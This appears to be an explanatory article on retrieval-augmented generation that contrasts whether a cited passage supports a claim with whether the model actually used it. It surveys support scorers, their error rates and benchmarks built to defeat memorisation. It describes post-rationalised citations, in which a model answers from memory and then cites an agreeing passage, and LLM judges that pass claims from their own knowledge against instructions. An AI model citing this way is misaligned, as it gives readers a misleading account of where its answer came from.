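# Why textual support does not show that a language model used its source

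## Two questions about a cited answer: is it supported, and where did it come from?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model and a collection of documents. When a user asks a question, a search component (the retriever) fetches matching passages, and the model receives the question and passages in one prompt and writes an answer. Many systems also instruct the model to add citations, usually small numbers that each point to a single passage. For example, Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give the model five passages of about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one) and require exactly one citation at the end of every sentence. Developers use RAG because language models on their own produce fluent falsehoods, known as hallucinations, and because readers can check a cited answer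 against its source.

A language model can state many facts without a passage in the prompt because it learned them in training. This knowledge is called parametric memory, after the parameters, or weights, that training adjusts. The model can still use it when it is given retrieved documents. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives the example of a medical system that answers a question about drug interactions from its training data, then cites a retrieved document that happens to confirm the answer. The answer is right and the document supports it, but the reader is misled about how the system arrived at it.

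A reliable passage supports a claim however the model arrived at it, so *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) seems to go too far in holding that a passage which merely agrees with a claim lacks confirmatory power. But if the model answers from memory, correcting the document collection may not change its next answer, and the reader can't tell this from the current answer.

A claim is one checkable statement in a model's answer. It can be longer than the words that carry the citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the citation is attached only to the word "tallest", but the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. A passage supports a claim if it entails the claim, meaning that the passage, taken as true, makes the claim true. Support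 therefore concerns only the two texts, and a false passage can support a false claim.

A claim's provenance is where it came from, which may be the retrieved passages, the model's parametric memory, or both. A claim has causal grounding in a passage if the passage influenced the model's production of it.

### Four cases

Wallat and colleagues illustrate the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" In each of their cases, the model has the answer in memory, writes that Berlin is Germany's capital, and adds a citation. The cases differ in what the cited passage contains and whether the model used it.

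| Case | Content of the cited passage | Supports the claim? | Used by the model? | Verdict of an accurate entailment check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supported and used | Berlin is the capital | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Supported but not used | Berlin is the capital | Yes | No | Pass |
| Used but not supporting | Bonn is no longer the capital | No | Yes | Fail |
| Neither | Only facts about Bonn | No | No | Fail |

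The two cases that pass have the same question, passages, answer and citation, word for word, and differ only in the process inside the model. When the model recalls "Berlin" and then picks a passage that agrees, Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, and the result is a post-rationalised citation.

The passage about Bonn shows the opposite error. A model could read that Bonn is no longer the capital, combine this with what it remembers, and answer Berlin. The passage would then have contributed to the answer, but the entailment check would still correctly reject it as support, because nobody could verify the claim from that passage.

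Post-rationalisation can also produce a citation that does not support the answer. Wallat and colleagues' example includes a document which mentions that Berlin has the best night-life. A model that already has its answer might cite this document simply because it contains the word "Berlin". An entailment check catches that mistake, but it misses post-rationalisation when the cited document does support the answer.

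Wallat and colleagues turn the distinction into a definition. Take a statement *s* that expresses a claim *c*, and a set *A* of documents that the system retrieved. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if

- *a* belongs to *A*;
- *a* supports *c*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *c*.

A program can easily verify membership in *A* by looking up the cited number in the list of retrieved documents, which rules out invented references. An entailment check tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. It does not test the causal condition, because it receives only the passage and the claim, with no information about the run that produced the claim. A failed check, if accurate, therefore shows that a citation is not faithful in this sense, but a passed check does not establish that it is. Van Dort and Heuss distinguish two questions, "Could this source support the claim?"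 and "Did this source cause the claim?", and hold that checks of this kind answer only the first.

The definition requires more than causal grounding. The citation of the Bonn passage does not meet it because the passage influenced the answer but does not support it.

Wallat and colleagues concede that their definition is somewhat abstract, and they derive two more concrete requirements from it. First, if someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one from other evidence or its own memory. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents to the prompt and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. Their experiment, which plants words from an answer in other documents, tests the second requirement. They leave the first to future work because, they say, it requires a deeper understanding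 of the model's internal process than current techniques allow.

### Corroborative and contributive attribution

Researchers use the word "attribution" for both questions. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) observed that its meaning differed between two research fields. People who work on citations use it to mean finding a source that supports an output, which Worledge and colleagues named corroborative attribution. People who study training data use it to mean finding the training examples that led the model to produce the output, which they named contributive attribution.

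Their corroborative evaluator takes a piece of the output and a source, and returns 1 if the source corroborates the piece and 0 otherwise. Corroboration can be an exact match, a valid paraphrase or entailment. Their contributive evaluator returns a number between 0 and 1 for how important a source was to a particular model, comparing that model with a counterfactual version trained without the source.

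Their running example is the diameter of the moon, which a model gives as 3,475 kilometres. Suppose the model is retrained without a certain document and answers "at least 3,000 kilometres". The original claim does not follow from this vaguer answer, so the document contributed. If the retrained model had instead answered "3,475,000 metres", the content would be the same, and the document would not count as a contributor. This test also uses entailment, but only to compare the two models' answers, and it relies on retraining to establish the cause.

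Under the corroborative definition, whether a source corroborates a sentence does not depend on which model wrote it. If a different model produced the same sentence, the same sources would corroborate it. Corroboration therefore cannot show what happened inside the model that produced a cited answer.

Worledge and colleagues restrict contributive attribution to training sources, but the cited passages in RAG arrive in the prompt. Abbas and colleagues naturally extend the terms to retrieved passages, though the counterfactual then involves removing or editing a passage and rerunning the same model, without retraining. The original definition is still useful because a claim the model recalls from memory originates somewhere in its training data, and no citation to a retrieved passage can identify that origin.

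### Two senses of "faithful"

Much of the confusion between support and provenance comes from the word "faithfulness", which reached RAG from two directions.

A summary is faithful if it stays within its source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if it contains a span of text that the input document does not support, even if the span is true. One of their models summarised an article about a London mayoral election and added the year, 2016, which was correct but absent from the article. They call this a factual hallucination. If the article had contained the year, it would have counted as faithful even if the model had still recalled it rather than taken it from the article.

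This did little harm for Maynez and colleagues' purpose. Human annotators judged summaries of 500 news articles and found that more than 90% of the claims that went beyond the document were wrong, so an unsupported claim was a good sign of an error. Maynez and colleagues also found that entailment measures tracked human judgements of faithfulness better than ROUGE, a standard score that counts overlapping words, and they proposed using entailment for automatic evaluation.

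In interpretability, the study of why a model produces the outputs it does, "faithful" has a different meaning. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausible if it convinces people. They warn against confusing the two, giving the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive explanation unrelated to how the model reached it. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people looking at an explanation can only assess its plausibility. They also doubt that a strict yes or no is attainable, and call for degrees of faithfulness instead.

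Both senses of "faithfulness" can apply to a citation. If the citation is treated as a reference, it should point to a text that supports the sentence, which is the summarisation sense. Wallat and colleagues treat it as a self-explanation, the model's account of where its answer came from, so the interpretability sense applies. They note that earlier work used "answer faithfulness" to mean support, which they call citation correctness.

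Evaluation software mostly follows summarisation in how it defines faithfulness. According to *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025), the "Faithfulness Score" of Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, is the share of claims in the response that the retrieved context supports. DeepEval, another such tool, uses a looser rule that counts a claim as faithful unless it contradicts the context. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, under this rule, faithfulness was 0.893 to 0.902 with retrieval and rose to 0.978 when the experimenters supplied no passages. The score rose because the claims had no context to contradict. An entailment rule would have avoided this result, because an empty context entails no factual claim, but the result shows that an answer can score high on "faithfulness" without using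 any source.

Other authors in the same field use "faithfulness" to mean nearly the opposite. For Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, a RAG model is unfaithful when it answers from parametric memory instead of the retrieved context, so their definition concerns where the answer came from. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two older senses, one for output that agrees with its input and one for explanations that match the reasoning behind a prediction. Unlike "support" and "causal grounding", "faithfulness" is therefore ambiguous, and readers have to check a faithfulness score's formula to know which property it measures.

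### When passage and memory would each have sufficed

Causal grounding is hard to establish in a common case, where the passage contains the answer and the model also knows it from memory. The obvious test of a cause is the but-for test, which removes the supposed cause and checks whether the outcome changes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) defines this test for RAG as Pr(*c* | *d* present) − Pr(*c* | *d* removed), where *c* is the claim and *d* is the document. Suppose a model answers "Berlin" with probability 0.99 when the passage is present and 0.98 when it is removed. The difference is only 0.01, so by this test the passage is barely a cause. If one could instead erase the fact from the model's memory and keep the passage, the answer would again stay the same, so memory would not count as a cause either, even though the answer must have come from at least one of them. Philosophers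 call such an outcome overdetermined. Abbas and colleagues give this as the likely reason why methods that delete passages separate the two origins poorly. The model can still produce the value from its remaining sources or from memory, so the drop in probability is small whichever of them drove the claim. "Derived from" can therefore mean several things. It can mean that the answer depends on the passage, which is the reading favored in *The Deterministic Horizon*. Under that reading, a citation for "Berlin" fails even if the model copied the word from the passage. It can also mean that the model would follow the passage if it disagreed with memory. Abbas and colleagues measure this by editing the passages, though they grant that a model might use a passage and still not follow the edit. Or it can mean that the computation that produced the word ran through the passage, and van Dort and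 Heuss argue that establishing this requires looking inside the model.

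## How support scorers reach a verdict

### AIS, the standard for human readers

Several of the best-known support scorers are modelled on Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a procedure that researchers at Google designed for people to use. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a sentence *s* as attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to *P*, *s*".

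Many sentences need rewriting before an annotator can apply this test. In the paper's running example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The annotator has to read this as "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A Wikipedia paragraph that gives his date of birth (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) then counts as support, although the annotator has to work out his age from the dates.

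Annotators first read the answer and the conversation before it, without the source, and decide whether they can understand everything in the answer. Rashkin and colleagues found that they had to hide the source at this stage to keep annotators strict, since a reader who has the source can use it to make sense of an unclear answer. If the answer is clear, the annotators see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of the information in the answer. One unsupported detail is enough for the whole answer to fail. Five annotators judge each answer, and the majority decides.

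Rashkin and colleagues define attribution as "the accurate use of source documents to support generated text", but their annotators rate only whether the source supports the text. They cannot observe use because they don't see how the system arrived at its answer. They also do not judge whether the source is true.

### AutoAIS

Paying five people per answer is expensive, so Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Attributed Question Answering*, studied an automatic version, AutoAIS. It uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. The premise is the cited passage, and the hypothesis combines the question and the answer. The scorer is an 11-billion-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, further trained on NLI examples. It returns the probability it assigns to the entailment label, and Bohnet and colleagues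 count 0.5 or more as a pass.

Bohnet and colleagues compared AutoAIS with human AIS ratings on 1,000 questions. Across the systems they tested, the two scores had a correlation of 0.96, so AutoAIS is a good guide to which system cites better on average. For individual answers, the correlation was much lower and varied between systems, so AutoAIS is a weaker guide to whether a particular citation holds. The researchers advise against reading single scores too closely.

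### ALCE, with a worked score

AutoAIS handles one passage per answer. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to longer answers in which each sentence can cite several passages. Its benchmark, ALCE, uses the same kind of NLI model to compute two scores. Citation recall measures whether the cited passages together support the sentence, and citation precision detects citations that contribute nothing to that support.

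Write φ(premise, hypothesis) = 1 if the NLI model finds entailment and 0 if it does not. For a sentence *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

- The citation recall of *s* is 1 if *C* contains at least one passage and φ(all of *C* joined together, *s*) = 1. Otherwise it is 0.
- A passage *c* in *C* is "irrelevant" if φ(*c*, *s*) = 0 and φ(the rest of *C*, *s*) = 1. In words, *c* does not support the sentence alone, and the other passages support it without *c*.
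- The citation precision of *c* is 1 if *s* has a recall of 1 and *c* is not irrelevant. Otherwise it is 0.

ALCE averages recall over the sentences of an answer and precision over its citations.

Take an invented answer of one sentence, "The Orlen Bridge opened in 1931 and is 412 metres long", which cites passages A and B. Passage A contains only the opening year, 1931. The score depends on what passage B contains, assuming that the NLI model makes no mistakes:

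| Content of passage B | A and B together entail the sentence? | A alone? | B alone? | Citation recall | Precision of A | Precision of B | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opened in 1931, 412 metres long | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 412 metres long | Yes | No | No | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 421 metres long | No | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, passage A loses its point because B supports the whole sentence. This is harsh, since A does support half of it, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their NLI model cannot recognise partial support. *ALiiCE* (2024) gives a real example from ALCE's data, where one passage supports a whole sentence, so ALCE treats a second, reasonable citation for part of it as redundant.

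ALCE's precision rule measures whether a reader needs a passage to verify the sentence. Like the but-for test, it removes the passage, but only from the scorer's input and only after the answer is complete. The passage stays in the generating model's prompt, and the model does not answer again. If the model copied "1931" from passage A, the precision of A in the top row is still 0, because B is enough to verify the year. If the model instead recalled both facts from memory and made little use of either passage, B still gets a precision of 1.

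### Ragas and the judges that followed it

Ragas, the evaluation toolkit whose "faithfulness" formula appeared above, replaces the NLI model with a prompted language model. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes two prompts. The first has the model break the answer into short statements. The second provides these statements and the retrieved context, and has the model give a brief explanation and a yes or no on whether the context supports each statement. The score is the share of statements that got a yes.

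The sentence about the bridge has two claims, the year and the length. If passage B gives the length as 421 metres, Ragas counts one of the two claims as supported and returns 0.5, where ALCE returned 0. Ragas also compares each claim with everything the system retrieved, so the answer's choice of which passage to cite doesn't affect the score.

To validate the score, Es and colleagues chose 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the training cutoff of the model they used. For each page, they had ChatGPT answer a question twice, once with the page's introduction in the prompt and once without any context. Human annotators picked the more faithful answer. Ragas scores matched their choices in 95% of cases, while scores from a simpler prompt, which asked ChatGPT for a mark out of ten, matched in 72%. This is good evidence that Ragas detects support, but the test doesn't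 cover answers that the model recalls from training and the passage also supports. The model could hardly have recalled events from after its training, so its answers without the introduction were probably unsupported by it.

Later judges mostly have longer instructions and finer labels. The judge in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests clinical answers, receives the question, one claim and the verbatim quotation that the claim cites from a medical guideline. Its instructions forbid outside knowledge and allow the question only as background. The possible verdicts are fully supported, partially supported, not supported and contradicted, and when two seem equally good the judge must choose the less generous one. *InsightRAG* (2026), which generates surveys of scientific literature, gives its judge one claim and the full text of the cited paper, and asks for a label and the strongest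 supporting passage.

Other developers train small models for the task, because calling a large model for every claim is expensive. AttrScore, which *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes as a fine-tuned language model, separates claims that contradict the source from those that go beyond it. MiniCheck was trained on synthetic examples. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), it matched GPT-4 at checking claims against documents when it appeared in 2024.

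### What the scorers receive

| Scorer | Text under test | Evidence | Judge | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIS | Answer, with the earlier conversation | Source | Five people | Majority yes or no |
| AutoAIS | Question and answer | One cited passage | NLI model | 0 to 1, pass at 0.5 |
| ALCE | One sentence | The passages it cites | NLI model | Recall and precision |
| Ragas | Each claim in the answer | All retrieved context | Prompted language model | Share of claims supported |
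| Judge in *Verifiable by Construction* | One claim, with the question | One quotation | Prompted language model | Graded verdict |

Despite their differences, these scorers all work from finished text. None of them receives

- the generating model, with its weights, its internal states or the probabilities it assigned to its words;
- the answer that this model gives in a closed-book run, when it gets the same question and no passages;
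- the answer that it gives with other passages, for instance with passage A missing or with a different year in it.

Es and colleagues collected answers generated without context to check Ragas against human judgement, but the score itself does not require them. Bohnet and colleagues applied AutoAIS to systems that find the citation only after the answer is complete. In the best of these, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, answered with no retrieved passage in its prompt, and a retriever then looked for a paragraph containing the answer. AutoAIS passed 53.9% of the results. None of those paragraphs can have influenced the answer it supports, but the scorer's input does not show whether a paragraph was retrieved before or after the answer was written.

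### How accurate the verdicts are

Scorers make many errors even when judging support. The usual benchmark is LLM-AggreFact, a collection of eleven datasets in which people have labelled whether a document supports a claim. It uses balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing gives 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) lists MiniCheck's 7-billion-parameter version at 77.4% on average, with scores ranging from 59.2% on the ExpertQA dataset to 88.0% on REVEAL. On financial claims, *FISCAL* (2025) reports ordinary accuracy of 69.2% for the same checker on one dataset and 58.6% on another. A checker's leaderboard average may therefore differ greatly from its accuracy on a developer's own documents.

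Balanced accuracy also does not show which kind of error a checker tends to make, as *GauntletScore* notes, citing earlier work. A checker that passes 95% of supported claims and rejects 60% of unsupported ones scores 77.5%, and so does a checker with the two rates swapped. But the first lets through 40% of unsupported claims and the second only 5%, a difference that matters to anyone who uses a checker as a safeguard.

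Gao and colleagues found that ALCE matched human judgements in 85.1% of cases for citation recall and 77.6% for precision. When ALCE marked a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time, largely because some of these citations gave partial support. The scores also become too high when developers use them to select answers, because selection favours answers that the scorer overrates. For ChatGPT's ordinary answers to one set of questions, ALCE's recall of 75.3% was close to the human figure of 74.7%. When Gao and colleagues sampled four answers per question and kept the one with the highest ALCE recall, ALCE's figure rose to 83.9% but the human figure rose only to 79.3%.

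Large prompted judges still make mistakes about support. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a language-model judge agreed with researchers 69% of the time on whether the cited sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge marked the claim as fully supported and the researchers did not. Excluding one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations and found no statistically significant difference between them on factual support. This suggests that a cheaper judge may do as well, but the reference labels came from a panel of six language models, so the experiment measured agreement with other models and could miss errors that all of them share.

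Some errors recur across scorers:

- **Numbers.** *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) found that a small trained verifier sometimes set up a mathematical problem correctly and then got the arithmetic wrong. Verifiers can also be too literal. *Peerify* (2026), which checks reviewers' claims about scientific papers, examined 150 errors by hand. In 83 of them the verifier had the right passage and still refused to mark the claim as supported, because the passage did not repeat a detail such as an exact count word for word.
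- **Partial support.** Suppose that the sentence about the Orlen Bridge cites only passage A, which has the year but not the length. ALCE gives it a recall of 0. The judge in *InsightRAG* has a label for partial support, but the paper's headline rate counts partly and fully supported claims together, so by that rule the sentence would count as supported. The choice of rule can turn the same judgement into a pass or a failure.
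- **Long or scattered evidence.** ALCE joins all the cited passages into one premise, and *ALiiCE* shows a case in which the joined text exceeds the length that the NLI model can handle, so that the evidence may be cut off. More text does not always help a stronger model either. On the two groups of claims in *Peerify* that required reasoning over dispersed evidence, the best verifier reached accuracies of 0.442 and 0.536, and giving verifiers the full paper did not improve the results.

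Splitting a long document into sentences avoids the length limit, but the scorer then has to combine the separate verdicts. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) scored each retrieved sentence separately and then compared only the evidence for entailment with the evidence for contradiction. On a clinical dataset, this procedure assigned "Support" or "Contradict" to 978 of the 1,025 claims whose correct label was "Not Enough Evidence". For most of those 978, the NLI model had correctly put over 90% of its weighted probability on "neutral", but the combining rule discarded that probability and used only the small remainder. With the same rule, the NLI model did about as well as large language models on the SciFact dataset, so the failure is a warning about how developers assemble a scorer more than about NLI models in general.

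### Judges that already know the answer

A more troubling error for the question of provenance can occur when the judge is a language model. It may mark a claim as supported because the claim matches what the judge learned in training, rather than because the passage supports it.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, call this attestation bias. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they gave it the hypothesis with a premise whose verb phrase they had replaced at random. For example, the premise for "George Bush is a politician from Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas". Living in Texas does not make someone a politician, so the correct verdict is no entailment. LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B wrongly found entailment 1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times as often when they had labelled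 the hypothesis true. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises did entail their hypotheses by accident, but this would not by itself explain a doubling.

The same bias can make a judge look better than it is. A model can correctly say that "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube" just by remembering that Google owns YouTube. The reverse is not true, since a company can own another without having bought it, but a model that remembers the purchase may say that it is. McKenna and colleagues split their test data into cases where relying on memory gives the right label and cases where it gives the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second, and LLaMA scored 65.5 and 8.1. The size of the effect depends on the model and the data. On another dataset, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

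Later work found the bias again. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 82.04 when its memory agreed with the label and 0.00 when it did not. The paper's remedy raised the low score to 9.97 but lowered the high one to 56.14. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested a related task, in which a judge decides whether an answer matches a reference answer. The experimenters replaced the correct reference with another one, and judges often ignored the replacement. Accuracy fell very little when the replacement agreed with the judge's memory. The judges could therefore follow the instructions, and failed mainly when the reference conflicted with their memory.

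It is unclear whether better models will fix this. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o, used as a judge, leaned towards its own knowledge when it disagreed with human annotators, and suggests that newer models may be worse. The evidence for newer models is indirect, because GPT-5.2 was tested on answering questions when the context contradicted its memory, not on judging. Current judge prompts sensibly forbid the use of outside knowledge, but McKenna and colleagues found that telling the models they tested to ignore what they remembered changed little. Those models are several generations old, so a developer would need to repeat the random-premise test on a current judge to know whether the instruction works now.

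For cited answers, this bias is worst for widely known facts, where it is also hardest to notice. A generating model is most likely to recall these facts without the passage, and a judge is most likely to have learned them already, since both models probably trained on much of the same text. The claim and the verdict can then both come from training rather than from the passage, so a recalled claim can pass even when its citation does not quite support it.

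### "Grounded" and "faithful" as names for support

Published results rarely call these scores "support". In Ragas, Es and colleagues define faithfulness as the idea that "the answer should be grounded in the given context", then measure whether its claims can be inferred from that context. Ragas works with LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used frameworks for building RAG systems, and its wording has spread along with the tool. *ragR* (2026), a version for the programming language R, describes the score as measuring whether the answer "is grounded in the retrieved context". *QuIM-RAG* (2025) describes it as how well the retrieval system "grounds the generated responses", which implies that retrieval affected the answer, but its formula is still the share of supported claims.

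The same is true of scores outside Ragas. *InsightRAG* calls its judge a "citation-faithfulness evaluator" and instructs it to decide only whether the paper supports the claim. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) likewise uses "citation faithfulness" to mean whether an existing passage supports the claim attached to it. *VeriGraph* (2026) reports a "Grounding Rate" for agents that analyse data. To compute it, the evaluation software splits the finished answer into claims, retrieves candidate evidence for them and asks a judge whether the evidence is enough. Because the software looks for the evidence after the agent has answered, a match shows that evidence for the claim exists, whether or not the agent relied on it.

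These names can lead readers to draw conclusions about the generating model's behaviour. In the biomedical comparison described earlier, the prompt included an instruction to use only the retrieved passages. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* takes the uniformly high DeepEval scores as a sign that this instruction suppresses hallucination regardless of the retrieval method. It may do so, but under DeepEval's rule, a model that ignored the instruction and answered from memory would have scored just as well wherever its memory did not conflict with the passages.

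## Why the passage and the claim cannot reveal the claim's origin

Suppose two language models receive the question "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" and the same retrieved passage, which gives the year as 1889. One model copies the year from the passage, while the other ignores the passage and recalls the year from training. Both write that the tower opened in 1889 and cite the passage.

A support scorer receives the passage and the claim, which are the same for both models, so the score is the same too. A more accurate scorer would not help, because even a perfect one would correctly pass both claims. Some prompted judges give different verdicts when run twice on the same input, but their chance of passing the claim is still the same for both models. Adding the question, the other retrieved passages or the citation to the input would not help either, since the two models share all of these.

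The models differ in what they would have written from a different passage. If the passage had given the year as 1899, the copying model would have written 1899 and the recalling model would still have written 1889. But the scorer has only the passage that the retriever returned.

In terms of probability, let *p* be the passage, *c* the claim, *O* the claim's origin and *f*(*p*, *c*) any score computed from the two texts. Then

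P(*O* | *p*, *c*, *f*(*p*, *c*)) = P(*O* | *p*, *c*).

Someone who already has the passage and the claim therefore learns nothing more about the claim's origin from the score. The two texts can still provide evidence of that origin. If few models could have recalled the claim, for example, there is good reason to think it came from the passage. The argument rules out a scorer that always identifies the origin, but a pass can still make one origin more likely than the other.

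### How much evidence a pass provides

Call a claim "derived" if the model took it from the passage and "recalled" if the model took it from parametric memory, leaving aside claims for which both would have sufficed. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the two origins after a claim turns out to be supported:

P(derived | supported) / P(recalled | supported) = [P(derived) / P(recalled)] × [P(supported | derived) / P(supported | recalled)]

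The first bracket is the odds before the check. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often derived claims have support than recalled claims do. If the ratio is 1, passing the check is no evidence of the claim's origin.

The numbers in this table are invented. They assume a perfect scorer and even odds before the check.

| Type of fact | P(supported \| derived) | P(supported \| recalled) | Likelihood ratio | P(derived) before | P(derived) after a pass |
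| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Famous | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 50% | 51% |
| Obscure | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 50% | 90% |

A model usually remembers a famous fact correctly, and a reliable passage usually agrees, so claims recalled from memory pass a support check nearly as often as claims derived from the passage. If the fact is obscure, a model that ignores the passage will mostly get it wrong, and the passage will not support its answer. As models learn more, a pass on the same question therefore becomes weaker evidence that the model used the passage.

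The 0.95 is plausible. For the four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested, 85.7% to 99.5% of the derived claims with citations cited a passage containing the value in question, although containing a value is a looser standard than entailing the claim.

The result also depends on the odds before the check. An auditor who was already 90% sure that a claim about a famous fact was derived would still be about 90% sure after the claim passed. The bottom row of the table has the same figure, but nearly all of the confidence in that case came from the check, whereas almost none does here. The starting odds also tend to be lower for famous facts. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled 13.2% of the claims whose value it could produce without any passage, against 2.9% of the others.

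Scorer errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose a scorer passes 90% of supported claims and wrongly passes 20% of unsupported ones. For the obscure fact, it passes 86.5% of derived claims and 27% of recalled ones, so the likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to 3.2 and the final probability from 90% to 76%. A better scorer can bring the ratio back up to 9.5, but for the famous fact the ratio is only 1.06 even with a perfect scorer.

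### Documents that memory cannot cover

Passing a support check is therefore weak evidence that the model used the passage if the benchmark is built from Wikipedia, which most language models have seen in training. It is strong evidence if the model cannot have learned the document beforehand, and several recent datasets rely on this principle.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, started from three benchmarks. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA require a model to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and QASC contains multiple-choice science questions. Their method, SeedRG, uses a language model to replace the named entities in a question, its answer and its passages with new ones of the same type, and checks that the chain of reasoning stays the same. SeedRG then prompts a model with the new question three times without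 any passage, and discards the question if any reply contains the answer. In one case, a question about the nationality of the Hurlingham Reggae Band's lead singer became one about the singer of "Mellow Vibes Harmony". Without a passage, the model answered the original correctly and replied "Unknown" to the new version.

The table shows how often GPT-5 answered correctly in a closed-book run. The last two columns use this accuracy as a stand-in for P(supported | recalled) and keep the invented values of 50% and 0.95 from above.

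| Benchmark | Questions | Closed-book accuracy, original | Closed-book accuracy, new entities | P(derived) after a pass, original | P(derived) after a pass, new entities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 74 | 50.0% | 1.4% | 66% | 99% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 70 | 62.9% | 11.4% | 60% | 89% |
| QASC | 100 | 75.0% | 14.0% | 56% | 87% |

These samples are small, and the 1.4% is a single correct answer. The closed-book figures probably also understate how often recalled answers are right on the original benchmarks. They average over all the questions, but a model with passages in its prompt is more likely to answer from memory when it knows the answer. If so, a pass on the original questions is even weaker evidence than the table shows. The replacement also worked less well for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still answered 13.5% of the new HotpotQA questions without a passage,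 down from 45.9%.

In *SynthWorlds*, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) built two versions of a document collection that differ only in their names and dates. Geoffrey Hinton in one is Caleb Ardent in the other, and the University of Toronto is the University of Metrovale. Each version has the same 1,200 questions. Without any documents, models had F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, of about 20 out of 100 on the real names and close to 0 on the invented ones. When Gu and colleagues gave the models the necessary documents along with some irrelevant ones, they scored as well or better on the invented names. Unfamiliar names therefore did not make the documents harder to read, and Gu and colleagues suggest that such names may help because memory no longer interferes.

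Real documents can serve the same purpose if they are newer than the model's training data. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, wrote 115 questions about German laws that parliament had amended after the models' training data ended. In one question, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the law required a signed letter, but from January 2025 an email was enough. Another language model graded the answers on several criteria, and the percentages below are the shares of answers that received full marks.

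| ChatGPT-5.1's answers | Without documents | With retrieved statutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct outcome | 40.0% | 83.5% |
| Correct version of the law | 13.9% | 74.8% |
| Correct legal reasoning | 0% | 49.6% |

Many of these questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model can get the outcome right by guessing. If the two columns stand in for recalled and derived claims, a correct outcome is about twice as likely when the claim is derived, and a correct version of the law is about five times as likely. None of the 115 answers without documents got full marks for reasoning. A detailed claim that passes is therefore much better evidence of derivation than a bare "yes".

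Amended facts have another advantage over entirely new ones. Prior and colleagues kept only questions on which the old and new law lead to different outcomes, so a model that recalls the old rule gives the wrong answer under the current statute. This may be why, without documents, the models did worse than a coin toss.

A model's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what it can recall. *NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on weekly news quizzes without any articles. The model's accuracy dropped sharply for news from around March 2023, although its reported cutoff was December of that year. On later news it still beat the 25% expected from guessing among four options, probably because common sense eliminates some of the wrong ones. An answer reached this way is neither derived from the passage nor recalled, so a claim can have a third origin.

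News also stops being new once developers train the next model on it. Glockner and colleagues avoided this by having a language model invent the news, producing 1,800 articles about 150 fictional events. They checked the invented names against Wikipedia to exclude well-known real ones. To reduce the risk that the model would retell real events under new names, they had it propose several incompatible options for each next event and used software to pick one at random.

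Much the same is true of an organisation's private documents, but they can also contain public information. An internal memo may quote a public statute or give a competitor's founding year, and the model could have recalled either.

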